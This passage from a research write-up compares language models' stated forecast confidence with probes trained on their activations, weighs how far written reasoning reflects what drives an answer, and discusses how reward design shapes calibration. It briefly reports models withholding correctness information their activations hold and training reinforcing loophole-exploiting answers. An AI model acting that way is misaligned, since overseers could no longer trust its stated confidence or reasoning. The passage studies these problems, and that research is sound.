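The study's main method gets a probability from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the model's final answer would be correct, and left the model unchanged.

| Model | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe |
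|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 |

When the Eternis model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. A Brier reward penalizes errors of that size by about 0.05 and 0.10 per question, so further training on a proper score would have had overconfidence to correct.

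There is only weak evidence that the model believes 70% when it states a confidence of 93%, because the researchers trained the probe on whether answers turned out to be correct. A probe trained this way could be well calibrated without detecting a belief, just as a formula fitted to a weather station's readings can predict rain with good calibration although the station has no beliefs. For the Eternis model, the probe was no better than the stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones, so its advantage may only be a correction of the scale, which anyone could make by replacing "93%" with "70%". In a separate test on mathematics, the researchers corrected a trained model's stated confidence this way, and it was then slightly better calibrated than the probe, at 0.125 against 0.143.

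GLM-4.5-Air provides stronger evidence. Its probe rated a right answer above a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's stated confidence. A gap remained after the researchers removed cases where the reasoning had already mentioned a probability. The model therefore held some information about correctness that was missing from its stated forecast, and rescaling that forecast could not have supplied it.

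The written reasoning is not a reliable guide to belief either. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the Eternis model's prompt. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than 5 points, but in 107 of them the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. In 79% of those 107, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast. When the researchers made a larger model from the same family skip the reasoning, it still gave its usual answer to 67% of test questions, with almost the same confidence. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

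A proper reward favours the probability that best fits the outcomes across all the cases a trained model treats alike, which is a more modest goal than sincerity. Suppose the model can't distinguish two kinds of ceasefire that occur equally often, one with a 90% chance of holding and the other with a 50% chance. Its best forecast for both is then 70%. If its activations do distinguish them and it still forecasts 70% for both, it is leaving out information that a proper reward would favour including. Probes can help find such cases, even if what they measure doesn't amount to a belief.

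### Is the reward the main lever?

Some evidence suggests that developers should concentrate on the reward. Ordinary training on right and wrong answers does not reward a model for expressing doubt. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* finds that such training improves performance but leaves models highly overconfident, whereas supervised fine-tuning improves calibration. Damani and colleagues greatly improved calibration by adding a Brier term to the reward, and a change of reward made OpenForecaster answer "Unknown" less often.

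Others can point to experiments in which the result changed although the reward did not. Removing one division from the training algorithm eliminated the overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec found. AlphaBet's Brier penalty fell from 0.668 to 0.626 when the model was trained to forecast the same events at several dates instead of one, whereas the best and worst of the five proper rules differed by only 0.008. The starting model also matters, because training reinforces the loophole-exploiting answers that a model already tends to produce.

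These results conflict less than they seem to. The first group of experiments compares rewards that score a stated probability with rewards that don't. The second mostly compares proper rewards with each other or improves the training around them. Once the reward is proper, the optimiser, the data and the evidence probably matter more than the choice of scoring rule, but they can't compensate for an improper reward. In the ceasefire example, less noise and longer training bring the model closer to always predicting sporadic fighting.

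This suggests a direct test, which none of these experiments included. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same open-ended questions, one with a plain similarity reward and the other with a kernel score, and repeat this at several penalty strengths, always without GRPO's division. They would then sort the sampled forecasts by meaning and compare their frequencies with what happened. If the theory is right, weakening the penalty should make the frequencies less accurate for the model trained on similarity and more accurate for the one trained on the kernel score.
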